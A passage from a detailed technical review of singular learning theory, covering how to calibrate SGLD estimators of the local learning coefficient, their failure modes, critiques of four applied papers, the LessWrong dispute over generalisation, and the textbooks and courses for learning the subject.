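No step size gets all three groups right. At $10^{-5}$ the total is within 3% of the truth, but only because the errors offset each other, with the stiff group 11 too high and the shallow group 7 too low. Between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ the estimate is at least 23% too low throughout, even though it barely changes and so looks like a plateau.

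The difficulty comes from the spread of curvatures, because the stiffest direction limits the step size and the shallowest determines how many steps the chain needs. One remedy is RMSProp preconditioning, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. In this example gradients scale as $\sqrt h$, so the ratio between the speeds of the fastest and slowest directions falls from 10,000 to 100.

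### Calibrating the sampler

The steps below combine the troubleshooting guide in Lau and colleagues with checks that the example suggests.

1. **Fix the baseline.** Compute $L_n(w^*)$ on the whole dataset, or on the same minibatches that the chain will use. Start with γ between 1 and 10 and β = $1/\log n$.
2. **Sweep the step size** over several powers of ten and plot $\hat\lambda$ against it. Look for a range where the estimate is flat, below the sizes at which it shoots up.
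3. **Sweep β** by a factor of a few in each direction. The theory allows any constant multiple of $1/\log n$, so the estimate should change little if $n$ is large enough for the asymptotic formula.
4. **Inspect the loss traces.** The loss should rise from $L_n(w^*)$ and then level off. Lengthen the chain until it does, and discard everything before that point. Lau and colleagues often discard the first 90%.
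5. **Compare chains** with different random seeds, then run one chain several times longer. The longer run matters because all the chains start at $w^*$ and can agree with each other while all are too low.
6. **Test on a model with known λ**, such as a deep linear network of similar size, with the same settings and a realistic amount of noise in the labels.

For the second step, the guide recommends a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a sampler that corrects numerical error by rejecting some of its steps. One computes the probability that MALA would have accepted an SGLD step, checking perhaps one step in twenty, and aims for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

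Two details of the guide need correcting. It advises increasing the step size when acceptance is below that range, but low acceptance indicates numerical error, so the step size should decrease. Its formula for the proposal probability also assumes noise of variance 2ε, while the SGLD update adds noise of variance ε, so the formula needs ε/2 in place of ε.

Settings found for one network may not suit another. Lau and colleagues lowered the step size from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-8}$ as their networks grew from a thousand parameters to a hundred million. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) proposes a way to find the order of a singularity without sampling, and describes the calibration sweep as the sampling estimator's main overhead because each new model needs its own.

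### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| $w^*$ is not at a minimum | $\hat\lambda$ is negative | Train further |
| The chain drifts to a lower-loss region | The loss trace falls below $L_n(w^*)$ partway through | Smaller ε, or larger γ |
| The chain diverges | Spikes in the loss, $\hat\lambda$ above half the parameter count, invalid numbers | Smaller ε and more steps |
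| The chain has not converged | $\hat\lambda$ grows with chain length | More steps, or preconditioning |
| The estimate depends on γ | $\hat\lambda$ changes steadily as γ does | Report the whole curve |
| Minibatch noise biases the estimate | $\hat\lambda$ falls as the batch grows | Larger batches, or smaller ε |

**Negative estimates.** If the loss at $w^*$ is slightly above the bottom of its valley, the chain moves down to the bottom and the estimate falls by $n\beta$ times the difference in loss. With a million data points, an excess loss of 0.0014 lowers an estimate of 100 to about zero. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that on a slope with no curvature the estimate is $-(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$, where $g$ is the gradient. With the same million data points, a gradient of length 0.001 gives −5,200 at γ = 1 and −52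 at γ = 100.

According to *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a negative estimate means that $w^*$ is not a minimum of the training loss. Lau and colleagues also list a second cause, that $w^*$ is a minimum but the chain has moved to a region of lower loss. In their experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier, they removed the rare negative and divergent runs by hand. This makes the plot cleaner, but a run whose estimate stayed just above zero may have the same fault as the negative runs.

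**Chains that look converged.** In the bowl example with ε = $10^{-6}$, the average loss in the retained part of the chain rises by only about 1%, which is invisible against moment-to-moment fluctuations of about 9%. The chain gives an estimate of 115, and chains with different seeds would give about the same, but an exact sampler with the same γ would give 144. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can mean serious underestimation.

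The choice of sampler also affects whether a failure is visible. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) found that SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning fails conspicuously when the step is too large, with estimates orders of magnitude above half the parameter count. A sampler modelled on the Adam optimiser gets worse gradually, with no obvious spikes in its loss trace. On a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without warning.

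Estimates can change with γ, which sets the strength of the localising term. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as sampling a region large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but small enough to exclude nearby minima. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* calls the localising term ad hoc and notes that such estimators need many epochs to settle.

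An estimate that rises as γ falls points to shallow directions. A strong spring limits how far the chain moves in these directions, so they add little to the estimate. An exact sampler on the bowl gives 97 at γ = 100 and 144 at γ = 1, even though weakening the spring enlarges the neighbourhood, which can never raise the true coefficient. An estimate that falls as γ falls suggests that the chain has reached a more singular point or a different solution.

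An estimate that does not change with γ can also mislead. The spring takes about $1/(\varepsilon\gamma)$ steps to act, which is 50 million steps for the settings that Lau and colleagues used on their largest networks. Their chains had only 50,000 steps. In that time, noise alone moves an unconstrained weight by about 0.03, while the spring would allow it to move by about 1. The samples therefore stayed local because the chains were short, not because of γ. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard what determines a chain's effective range in practice as a central open problem.

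**Minibatch bias.** A minibatch gradient is noisy, and the sampler multiplies that noise by $n\beta$. If one example's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ in some direction, the extra noise relative to the noise that SGLD adds deliberately is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(n\beta)^2\sigma^2}{4m}.$$

When the model fits the true distribution, $\sigma^2$ equals the curvature $h$. With ε = $10^{-6}$ and batches of 500, the ratio for the stiff group in the bowl is 2.6, so that group would contribute 184 to the estimate instead of 51.

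The baseline can add a larger error. Lau and colleagues compute $L_n(w^*)$ on the full dataset, but Hitchcock and Hoogland subtract the loss on the chain's first minibatch. If the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.1, a batch of 500 from a million examples gives an error of about 320 in $\hat\lambda$. Using the minibatch does little harm when the labels are nearly noiseless, but it would ruin an estimate on text.

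### Tests against known coefficients

No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples these posteriors correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland reviewed the existing convergence proofs and found that they require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the proofs do not apply to linear networks with two or more layers.

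If the loss is $w^4$, a chain that gets too far from zero overshoots by more at each step and explodes. With ε = $10^{-7}$ and a million data points, this happens beyond a distance of about 12, which a short chain starting at the minimum will almost never reach. It is therefore plausible that local sampling works, but the evidence for this is experimental.

The first large test was on deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients are known. Furman and Lau reported accurate estimates for networks of up to 100 million parameters, and Lau and colleagues describe the full design. They generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million, and reduced the rank of each weight matrix at random with probability one half. They used each network to generate its own training data of 100,000 or a million examples. They tuned the sampler once per size class and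 reported between 54 and 100 runs for each.

The estimates followed the exact values closely across the whole range. They were still accurate when the sampler started from weights trained by gradient descent for 50,000 steps. Each run took less than 15 minutes on one GPU.

Three features of the design made the test easier than a real application:

- The exact values are global coefficients, while the estimates are local.
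- The labels contained no noise. Every example therefore has a zero gradient at the true parameter, and minibatch bias nearly vanishes there.
- In deep linear networks, the coefficient is always half the number of directions that lead out of the solution set. Directions like the one in $w^4$, which contribute less than ½, are missing.

To isolate the effect of minibatches, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the full dataset, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers agreed at every size, and SGLD was much faster. But these labels were also noiseless. With ordinary label noise, the same settings at 100,000 examples would make the gradient noise almost six times the deliberate noise in a direction of curvature 1. Both samplers also used the same step size and starting point, so the comparison would not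 expose a shared failure to converge.

Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed the first of the three weaknesses by constructing linear networks in which the exact local coefficient is known at each chosen point. Their "special" points are the most singular, where many families of solutions meet, and their "generic" points are more typical. They tested five samplers on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with 100 problems per class and one chain of 50,000 steps for each. For the generic points, however, they had to use networks with about 10,000 parameters, because computing the exact coefficient is too slow for larger ones.

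Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because an estimate that is too low at small step sizes and too high at large ones must cross the true value somewhere, as in the bowl example. The range of step sizes that work is more informative. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range than plain SGLD and varied less between runs. Plain SGLD was accurate only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs were already diverging.

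The error also depended on the kind of point. On the smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at generic points and too low at special ones, while the RMSProp and Adam versions were too high at generic points. A sampler's error can therefore change as a network moves from an ordinary solution to a more singular one, even when its settings stay the same. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates from RMSProp and Adam.

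Results on nonlinear networks are harder to judge because the networks' exact coefficients are unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland also ran both kinds of SGLD on single attention heads in a four-layer transformer. The RMSProp version gave consistent curves over training across a range of step sizes and plain SGLD did not, but this experiment could measure only consistency.

### A proposal for removing evaluation noise

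Another estimator uses the variance of the loss and needs no baseline. When the volume law holds with $m=1$, the tempered loss above its minimum follows a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$ and variance $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$. So $(n\beta)^2$ times the variance of the loss estimates λ, and adding a constant to the loss does not change the estimate. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* introduced this estimator and proved that it converges to λ under the theory's assumptions.

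The variance estimator needs the loss on the full dataset, because minibatch noise inflates the estimate. Suppose again that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples. With a million data points and batches of 500, evaluation noise alone would add about 105,000 to the estimate.

Cai proposes to measure this noise and subtract it. At every retained step, Cai evaluates the loss on several fresh minibatches while holding the parameters fixed. These losses differ only because of evaluation noise, so their variation shows how much of the variation between steps to subtract. Cai proves that the result is an unbiased estimate of the loss variance along the path the chain took, even if the chain has not converged.

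Cai then tracked five small networks during training on MNIST handwritten digits. At epoch 40, the correction removed 77.5% of the raw variance. The raw estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five networks, while the corrected estimate fell until the middle of training and then rose. Cai repeated the analysis with four strengths of the spring, and the corrected estimate's early fall and late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and strength.

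The correction does not fix the path, so numerical error and gradient noise in the SGLD updates remain. It also doesn't help when the parameters are not at a minimum. On a pure slope, the usual estimate is negative and the variance estimate is positive with the same magnitude, so a user who switches to the variance estimator loses the negative value as a useful warning sign.

### An absolute value, a ranking or a change

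**An absolute value** is the hardest of the three claims to defend. The evidence for it comes from deep linear networks with tuned settings. For a nonlinear network, an estimate far below the parameter count does not show that λ is low, because an unconverged chain can be wrong by a very large factor. For example, the earlier regular model with a million parameters and $K=\sum_iw_i^2/i^2$ has λ = 500,000. An exact sampler with γ = 1 and a million data points would give about 300, and a chain with the settings that Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks would give about 10.

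For a network with 1.9 million parameters trained on MNIST, Lau and colleagues report an estimated local learning coefficient of about 1,000, with little variation over 80 training runs. The chains ran for 400 steps with ε = $10^{-5}$, so only directions with curvature above roughly 0.03 had time to settle. The small variation shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not how many shallower directions it misses.

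**Ranking models** requires less accuracy from the sampler, since an error shared by all the models cancels. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often two estimates had the same order as the exact values. For the RMSProp and Adam versions, the order was right at smaller step sizes than accurate values required. But their networks varied widely in size even within one class, so many pairs had very different coefficients and were easier to order than two networks whose coefficients differ by 5%.

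Lau and colleagues ranked ResNet18 models trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, using one group of sampler settings for each comparison and five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all went with higher test accuracy and lower $\hat\lambda$. But the chains were short. In 3,000 steps at step size ε = $2\times10^{-7}$, only directions with curvature above about 0.36 could settle. After $t$ steps, each shallower direction with curvature $h$ contributes about $\frac12n\beta h\varepsilon t$, so together they add a multiple of the sum of their curvatures, which is an old measure of flatness. The ranking may therefore owe more to ordinary curvature than to singularities. Running the chains ten times longer and checking whether the order stays the same would help to separate the two.

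Shirodkar compared the estimator with a count of inactive directions on networks trained for modular addition. Only 11 of 18 checkpoints gave a positive estimate and had sampling chains that agreed. Among these, both measures ranked every model from one family of optimisers above every model from another. The rank correlation over the seven distinct models was 0.71. Shirodkar treats the estimates as a ranking because they drift from the global coefficient by an amount that depends on the network's width, and notes that the sampler cannot resolve a single inactive direction. Such a direction contributes at most ¼ to λ, while the random term inherited from WBIC can be as large as 2 for λ = 100 and a million data points.

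Most alignment researchers use the estimator to detect **changes during training**, the use with the least direct support. Nobody has compared the estimates with exact coefficients along the training run of a large nonlinear network. The smallest case, the toy model of superposition, is encouraging because the estimate rose when the network moved to a solution with a higher coefficient. The RMSProp version also gives consistent curves for attention heads, so it measures something reproducible.

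Running the estimator on checkpoints throughout training exposes it to most of its failures. The curvature of the loss changes during training, so settings calibrated on the final network may be wrong for an early one. Early checkpoints may not be at a minimum, and some may be near saddles, where the learning coefficient is undefined. Evaluation noise also changes, and in Cai's experiment it was enough to reverse the sign of a trend. In Shirodkar's networks, the estimate and the count of inactive directions agreed between families, but within a single run one rose while the other fell.

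A sudden change in $\hat\lambda$ is more convincing if it appears at several step sizes, chain lengths and values of γ, and something else changes at the same training step, such as the network's behaviour on a particular task. Without those checks, it is unclear whether the jump comes from the network, a change in curvature or a chain that has stopped converging.

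## What is lost by learning only the estimator

A researcher can calibrate the sampler well and still draw the wrong conclusion from the estimate, because interpreting it requires the theory. Four applied papers show how much of the theory a researcher needs for this.

### Four applied papers

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, ask how many bits it takes to send a dataset to someone who already has the model's architecture. The sender first picks a distribution from a finite list that both parties have, then sends the data encoded with it. The code length for each distribution on the list is minus the logarithm of the fraction of parameter space that gives nearly the same distribution. With $n$ data points, the right tolerance for "nearly the same" is of order $1/n$, so describing the distribution takes $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ bits, up to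 a bounded term. For a normal model with only the mean unknown and $n=10{,}000$, $\lambda\log n$ is 6.6 bits. If we write the mean as $\mu^3$ and the true mean is zero, it is 2.2 bits.

The proof uses two results that depend on resolution of singularities, the volume law and Watanabe's result that the best-fitting distribution lies within order $1/n$ of the true one. The theorem assumes independent samples and an analytic model that contains the true distribution. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language, and propose treating each context window as one sample. They don't check the other assumptions for the Pythia language models in their experiments.

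The formula that links the theorem to those experiments is weaker. Quantising a network means rounding its weights to a grid, and the formula gives the bits needed per weight as $\frac\lambda d\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$, where ε is the tolerated rise in loss. To derive it, Urdshals and colleagues require a grid cell to have no more volume than the near-optimal set, as a surrogate for requiring the cell to fit inside that set. The volume condition can allow a grid that is much too coarse. For example, take the loss $w_1^2$ with a second, unused weight $w_2$ and a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. The condition allows a spacing of 0.1 because the unused weight adds volume to the near-optimal set, but rounding $w_1$ to such a grid can raise the loss by 0.0025, 25 times the tolerance.

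In the experiments, they rounded the weights of Pythia checkpoints and recorded how many grid values each needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number increased linearly with the estimated λ, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98 after they excluded some checkpoints from the fits. The formula doesn't account for this relationship. Even the smallest model has 14 million weights, and the estimates are in the hundreds, so raising λ by 100 should change the bits per weight by less than 0.00001.

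Ordinary curvature might explain why the two measurements rise together. The sampler ran at $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$. If we ignore its preconditioning, a direction of curvature $h$ contributes about $\frac12\cdot\frac h{h+10}$ to the estimate, which for small $h$ is proportional to $h$. Rounding to a grid of spacing $\Delta$ raises a quadratic loss by about $\Delta^2/24$ times the sum of the curvatures. Both measurements therefore increase with curvature, and would do so in a regular model too. The experiment is good evidence that the estimator measures something reproducible in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that singularities are involved.

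In their patterning paper, Wang and Murfet calculate with only posterior samples and linear algebra, without a resolution of singularities or an exact learning coefficient. They rely on the theory in the bracket experiment, where they argue that two solutions with equal loss differ in posterior weight only through λ, and so aim to change λ by changing the mix of training strings. They take this argument from the free energy formula without checking the formula's conditions.

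The volume definition shows a problem with this argument. The argument assumes that both solutions have zero loss on every training string, so the total loss $K$ is a weighted sum of nonnegative terms. Changing the weights while keeping them all positive leaves the new $K$ between two constant multiples of the old one, so λ can't change. This applies here because the added strings were of types that already occurred in the original data.

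Changing the mix can still affect which solution the posterior prefers, because it changes the constant factor in the volume. Suppose two strings constrain the same weight $w$, with losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$, and the share of the second rises from 1% to 10%. $K$ goes from $1.99w^2$ to $10.9w^2$. λ stays at ½, but the free energy rises by 0.85 at any large $n$. With 100 such weights it rises by 85. An effect of this kind could plausibly explain why the mean accuracy on held-out strings that separate the two rules was 0.31 with the original data, and 0.004 and 0.50 with the two altered sets. If so, the changes in estimated λ that Wang and Murfet report come from curvature at a finite tolerance, not from the exponent in the theorem.

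The other two papers do use exact coefficients. Chen and colleagues could find λ for the pentagon and the hexagon without a blow-up. Lau and colleagues relied on Aoyagi's formula, which comes from resolving singularities. Without it, they would have had no exact values for large networks to test their estimator against.

| Paper | Resolution or exact coefficient | What rests on the volume law or sampling | Left unchecked |
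|---|---|---|---|
| Urdshals and colleagues | Cited in the proof, none computed | Bits per weight; estimates for Pythia | Whether the checkpoints are minima; whether the model contains the truth |
| Wang and Murfet | None | Which solution the posterior prefers; susceptibilities | Conditions of the free energy formula |
| Chen and colleagues | Exact λ, by counting directions | Sampled posterior | Whether training follows the posterior |
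| Lau and colleagues | Exact λ, from Aoyagi's formula | The estimator itself | Whether local and global coefficients agree |

### The dispute over generalisation

The best-known argument about what λ means took place on LessWrong in November 2023. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. His example was a model with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four:

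$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}x^4 .$$

The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit the single data point $x=1$, $y=1$. Skalse claimed that $x^4$ has a lower λ than the simpler solutions, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. If so, the learner would favor a complicated function even though the model satisfies the theory's assumptions.

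The rules for sums and products of separate variables show that he was wrong about this example. If the data include enough values of $x$ to identify the function, $K$ is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. A coefficient that should be zero contributes ½ to λ, because its squared error is a product such as $a^2b^2c^2$, which has λ = ½. A coefficient that should be 1 imposes a single ordinary constraint and also contributes ½. So λ is 5/2 for all five functions.

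The multiplicity does differ, falling by one with each degree from 11 for the constant function to 7 for $x^4$. A higher multiplicity lowers the free energy, so this model slightly favours the constant. A product of five numbers is close to zero more often than a single number, so the prior already puts the high-degree coefficients near zero. With one data point, λ is ½ at every solution, because the loss depends on the parameters only through $f(1)$, and changing $\theta_1$ always changes $f(1)$.

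Skalse's general point still stands, because in the lookup-table example from Lau and colleagues the more complicated function has the lower λ.

Murfet accepted the general point in his replies, explaining that λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct parameter within a given model, not how simple a function is. He separated two questions that people call the generalisation puzzle. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data points can generalise at all, when the BIC suggests that it shouldn't. He thought the theory came close to settling this, apart from doubts about the infinite-data limit, relatively finite variance and the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the datasets people care about. He said the theory doesn't explain this, but reduces it to the question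 of why networks have a low λ on such data.

Skalse agreed with the split and said he had meant the unanswered question. He prefers to study the map from parameters to functions directly. In his view, a randomly drawn set of weights is exponentially more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, and gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing at random from the weights that fit the data. If so, he argued, the theory's mathematical tools add nothing to the explanation. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ already depends on this map, as well as on the prior and the true distribution. Foré is right about the definition, but Skalse's complaint is that Watanabe's theorems hold for any such map and so can't show what is special about neural networks.

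Murfet also conceded that expository posts had misled people. He had met people, at a meeting in Berkeley and elsewhere, who believed the theory had explained why neural networks generalise. He called the criticism of the messaging fair and said that misleading posts do the research a disservice. Liam Carroll, whose series included a post titled *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, defended his title by saying that almost nobody had heard of the subject when he wrote it and that the text was more careful.

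The stronger claim still appears. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, hosts a talk by Hoogland whose summary states that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize". Another summary on the site, dated September 2025, states more mildly that the theory Hoogland presents "seeks to understand and predict" generalisation. The evidence supports only the milder claim.

Exact coefficients could help with the question that remains open. Under Skalse's post, one commenter sketched an argument that if a network with three hidden units generates the data, a network with four has more units than it needs, and so has a lower λ than it would if the data needed all four. This is consistent with the known formulas for reduced-rank regression, where λ generally rises with the rank of the true matrix. Skalse replied that the argument assumes small networks describe the world well. Neither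 algebraic geometry nor sampling can establish that assumption, because it is a claim about data.

### Counting instead of geometry

Ege Erdil went further than Skalse and tried to do without continuous parameters. In *My impression of singular learning theory*, he treats a network as a map from a finite set of parameter settings to functions. The complexity $c(f)$ of a function is minus the logarithm of the share of settings that compute it. If training samples settings with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is the loss, it finds $f$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L(f)-c(f)}$. This account needs no calculus, and Erdil asked what the full theory predicts about learning that this account doesn't.

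One commenter replied that the volume definition of λ is essentially the same idea, and that "you don't need any mathematics beyond calculus to write that down". They thought researchers need resolution of singularities only to compute the value, and that $c(f)$ is harder to compute because it depends on details such as how the computer rounds numbers. The commenter is right about the definition, but the proofs also need resolution.

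Later in the discussion, another commenter gave an example of what the discrete account leaves out. The model is $\theta_1\theta_2x$ and the true function is zero, so the best parameters are the two axes. Every point on the axes computes the same function, so $c(f)$ is the same at the crossing as at any other point. Erdil answered that one should also round the functions, so that any product $|\theta_1\theta_2|$ below some small $\eta$ counts as zero. He estimated that a disc of radius $\sqrt\eta$ around the origin contains almost all the parameters that compute zero.

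That estimate is wrong. The contributions along the arms form a harmonic sum, which grows like a logarithm, and together they exceed the disc's contribution. On the square $[-1,1]^2$ with η = $10^{-4}$, the disc contains about 8% of the region. He lost the logarithmic factor, which makes the multiplicity 2. In a later comment, he assumed that the loss grows as a cube in directions where the Hessian vanishes, but the leading term of a loss at its minimum can't be cubic. For $a^2b^2$ at the origin, his assumption gives an exponent of ⅔ instead of ½.

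These mistakes don't undermine Erdil's scepticism. The near-optimal set concentrates at the crossing as the tolerance shrinks, but very slowly. For $K=a^2b^2$, the share of the set with both coordinates within 0.1 of zero is 18% at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ (about ten thousand data points), 55% at $10^{-8}$ and 76% at $10^{-16}$. Skalse had also doubted that crossings dominate without the infinite-data limit, and these figures support his doubt at realistic sample sizes.

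The commenters' best answer to Erdil was that it matters where training stops. If we change $\theta_1$ by 0.01 at the point (0, 1), the function becomes $0.01x$. If we change both parameters by 0.01 at the origin, it becomes only $0.0001x$. So small parameter changes affect the function less near a crossing, although this doesn't show that gradient descent goes there.

Erdil also reported that his own account failed a test. For training to match a Bayesian update on all the data, the learning rate would have to be about twice the number of parameters times the batch size, divided by the number of training tokens. With a billion parameters, batches of a million tokens and a trillion training tokens, that is 2,000, but engineers use learning rates far below 1. He concluded that the account was probably missing something important.

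### Who needs the algebraic geometry

The volume definition of λ and the rules for sums, products and constant multiples were enough to find all the errors in this section, and a reader can learn those in a few days. None of the errors came from ignorance of blow-ups. The best argument for learning algebraic geometry before estimating λ is that a reader who skips the resolution of singularities has to take the free energy formula on trust. Few people argue that everyone should learn it first, though the order of chapters in Watanabe's 2009 book implies it.

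The opposite position is that physics can replace most of the theory. The best argument for it is Dmitry Vaintrob's finite-size objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. If the theorems don't describe networks at realistic amounts of data, statistical physics is the more natural subject to learn. Erdil and Skalse would also drop the geometry, and instead count parameter settings or study the parameter map. This position is reasonable for someone who only measures trained networks, but it has no substitute for the exact coefficients of singular models, which researchers need to check whether a measurement is accurate.

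A middle position is to divide the labour, so that a team needs one or two people who know the geometry. The reply to Erdil about calculus supports this view, and research groups already work this way. The contribution statement in the compressibility paper credits Lau with the theory and Urdshals with leading the experiments. Having a specialist doesn't prevent every error, since the formula for bits per weight still appeared beside plots that it doesn't describe. Everyone who interprets the results also needs to know the volume definition.

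The best-supported view is that researchers need algebraic geometry to find the coefficients of most new models and to prove or extend the theorems, while running experiments requires sampling, statistics and the volume law.

| Research task | Mathematics it requires | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Track estimates of λ during training | Markov chain sampling, the volume law | Reading a change in curvature as a change in λ |
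| Choose training data with susceptibilities | Covariances, linear algebra, the rule for constant multiples | Expecting new weights on the same data to change λ |
| Predict which of two solutions the posterior prefers | The free energy formula, Gaussian integrals | Leaving out the prior, or a factor of 2 in the loss |
| Find λ when $K$ separates into sums and products | Calculus | Counting flat directions, or missing the multiplicity |
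| Find λ for a new model with coupled parameters | Ideals, blow-ups, Newton polygons | Using half the Hessian rank, or a polygon in bad coordinates |
| Test an estimator on solved models | Published formulas, local and global coefficients | Comparing a local estimate with a global value |
| Relate λ to compression | The volume law and the shape of the near-optimal set | Treating equal volume as if it meant that one set fits inside another |
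| Extend the theorems to new data or losses | Resolution as a black box, empirical processes | Using the formula where relatively finite variance fails |
| Explain why neural networks generalise | Exact coefficients for networks, and a theory of the data | Treating the formula λ/n as the explanation |

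## Choosing textbooks, courses and an order of study

Readers can learn the mathematics for these tasks without enrolling anywhere. There are two textbooks, several theses, recorded seminars, blog posts and a few university courses, and much of this material is free online. There seems to be no study of how well people learn from any of it, so the advice below is based on what each source covers and on mistakes people have made in public.

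### Watanabe's two books

The grey book (2009) and the green book (2018) cover much of the same theory in a different order.

| Subject | Grey book | Green book |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and definitions | Chapter 1 | Chapters 1–3 |
| Singularities and resolution | Chapters 2–3 | A simplified statement in chapter 6 |
| Zeta functions and volumes | Chapter 4 | Chapters 5–6 |
| Background in probability | Chapter 5, on empirical processes | Chapter 10 |
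| Regular models | A special case | Chapter 4 |
| Main theorems | Chapter 6 | Chapters 5–6 |
| Particular learning machines | Chapter 7 | Examples throughout |
| Posterior sampling | Briefly, in chapter 8 | Chapter 7 |
| Information criteria | Chapter 8 | Chapter 8 |

The grey book has the full proofs. *Learn about SLT*, a reading guide from Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to alignment, calls it "not an easy book to read" and warns that it covers the background from other fields quickly. Readers new to manifolds or Gaussian processes will want another textbook beside it.

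In the green book, Watanabe drops the assumption that the model contains the true distribution and adds exercises at the end of each chapter. He proves most results but takes some technical facts from the grey book as given. Neither book covers the sampling estimator, which came later, and neither is about gradient descent.

Most people should start with the green book. Chapter 1 of the grey book is also worth reading early, because it sketches the whole proof before giving any of the background. Only someone who wants to extend the theorems needs to read the whole grey book.

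### Suzuki's exercises and Lin's thesis

Joe Suzuki's *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan* consists of 100 exercises using Stan, a programming language for sampling from posteriors. A Python version is also available. The book suits a statistician who wants to compare models on real data and learn the theory along the way. It is less useful to someone studying large networks, where WAIC is seldom used.

Shaowei Lin's 2011 thesis is the best place to learn how to compute the real log canonical threshold, λ, by hand, though it contains little about neural networks. Windisch recommends it to his students as "well-structured and good to read". Lin's page, *Singular Learning*, has a sheet of useful facts about λ, and slides and problem sets from a workshop at Notre Dame in May 2013.

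Filan's wiki entry lists four master's theses from 2021 and 2022 that fall between the thesis and the blog posts. Spencer Wong's is about the algebraic geometry of two-layer networks, and Matt Farrugia-Roberts's is about the ways a network's parameters can be redundant.

### How the alignment groups teach

Daniel Murfet's seminar at metauni, a community that meets on the online game platform Roblox, worked slowly through Watanabe's theory in 2022 and 2023. Judging by the titles of the recordings, session 7 covered the asymptotics of the free energy, and sessions 12 and 13, about three hours together, covered the main theorem. Later sessions moved on to scaling laws, in-context learning, open problems and Newton diagrams. The seminar was still on metauni's schedule in May 2025. The recordings are useful for readers who get stuck in the grey book, but they are a poor first introduction because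 the main theorem comes so late.

The summit in Berkeley from 19 June to 1 July 2023 was much more compressed. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) describes the first week as a Primer, a series of live-streamed tutorials on the theory, the statistical physics behind it and a research agenda for alignment. The second week was for research talks. The summit produced more than 20 hours of lectures. The original link to them stopped working, but Liam Carroll later supplied a new one.

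Carroll wrote his series, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, to accompany the Primer. It grew out of his master's thesis, with Murfet as supervisor and editor. He says readers need only basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus, and no algebraic geometry. After an overview, the four main posts cover λ as an effective dimension, the free energy formula, the redundancies of two-layer ReLU networks and phase transitions in those networks.

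Liam Carroll's series "Distilling Singular Learning Theory" is the best first reading for most people, though Carroll uses "the WBIC" to mean the free energy expansion, not Watanabe's tempered average.

Zach Furman wrote his exercises because he found examples easier to learn from than fully general theorems, and he expects readers to have finished Carroll's series or something equivalent. A reader pointed out that exercise 14a has a stray minus sign and that exercise 17 treats $\sin x$ as a smooth, invertible map from $(-\pi,\pi)$ to $(-1,1)$, although it is invertible only on $(-\pi/2,\pi/2)$. Someone who notices the second error without help probably understands why some changes of variable preserve λ and others don't.

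For the estimator, Timaeus provides example notebooks with its software package, devinterp.

### The two tracks

Timaeus's guide starts all readers with the same introductory dialogue, then divides them into two groups. People with a background in mathematics, physics or statistical learning theory take the theoretical track, which consists of Carroll's series, Furman's exercises, a survey by Watanabe and then the two textbooks. The guide says of the exercises that "reading is not enough."

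People with a background in machine learning take the applied track. They read three pieces on estimating the local learning coefficient: the paper by Lau and colleagues, a blog post by Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden explaining it, and Furman and Lau's test on deep linear networks. They then try the notebooks, read summaries of papers on developmental interpretability, and apply the estimator to their own models.

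The applied track leaves out the pen-and-paper exercises and makes the lecture that builds intuition for the learning coefficient optional. That lecture should be required, because the volume definition exposed the errors in the previous section. A second version of the guide partly fixes this by telling applied readers to start with the theoretical foundation if they haven't already, but it doesn't specify how much of it to study.

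The applied reading also needs updating, since it omits Hitchcock and Hoogland's comparison of samplers. Physicists have no track of their own.

### Courses for mathematicians

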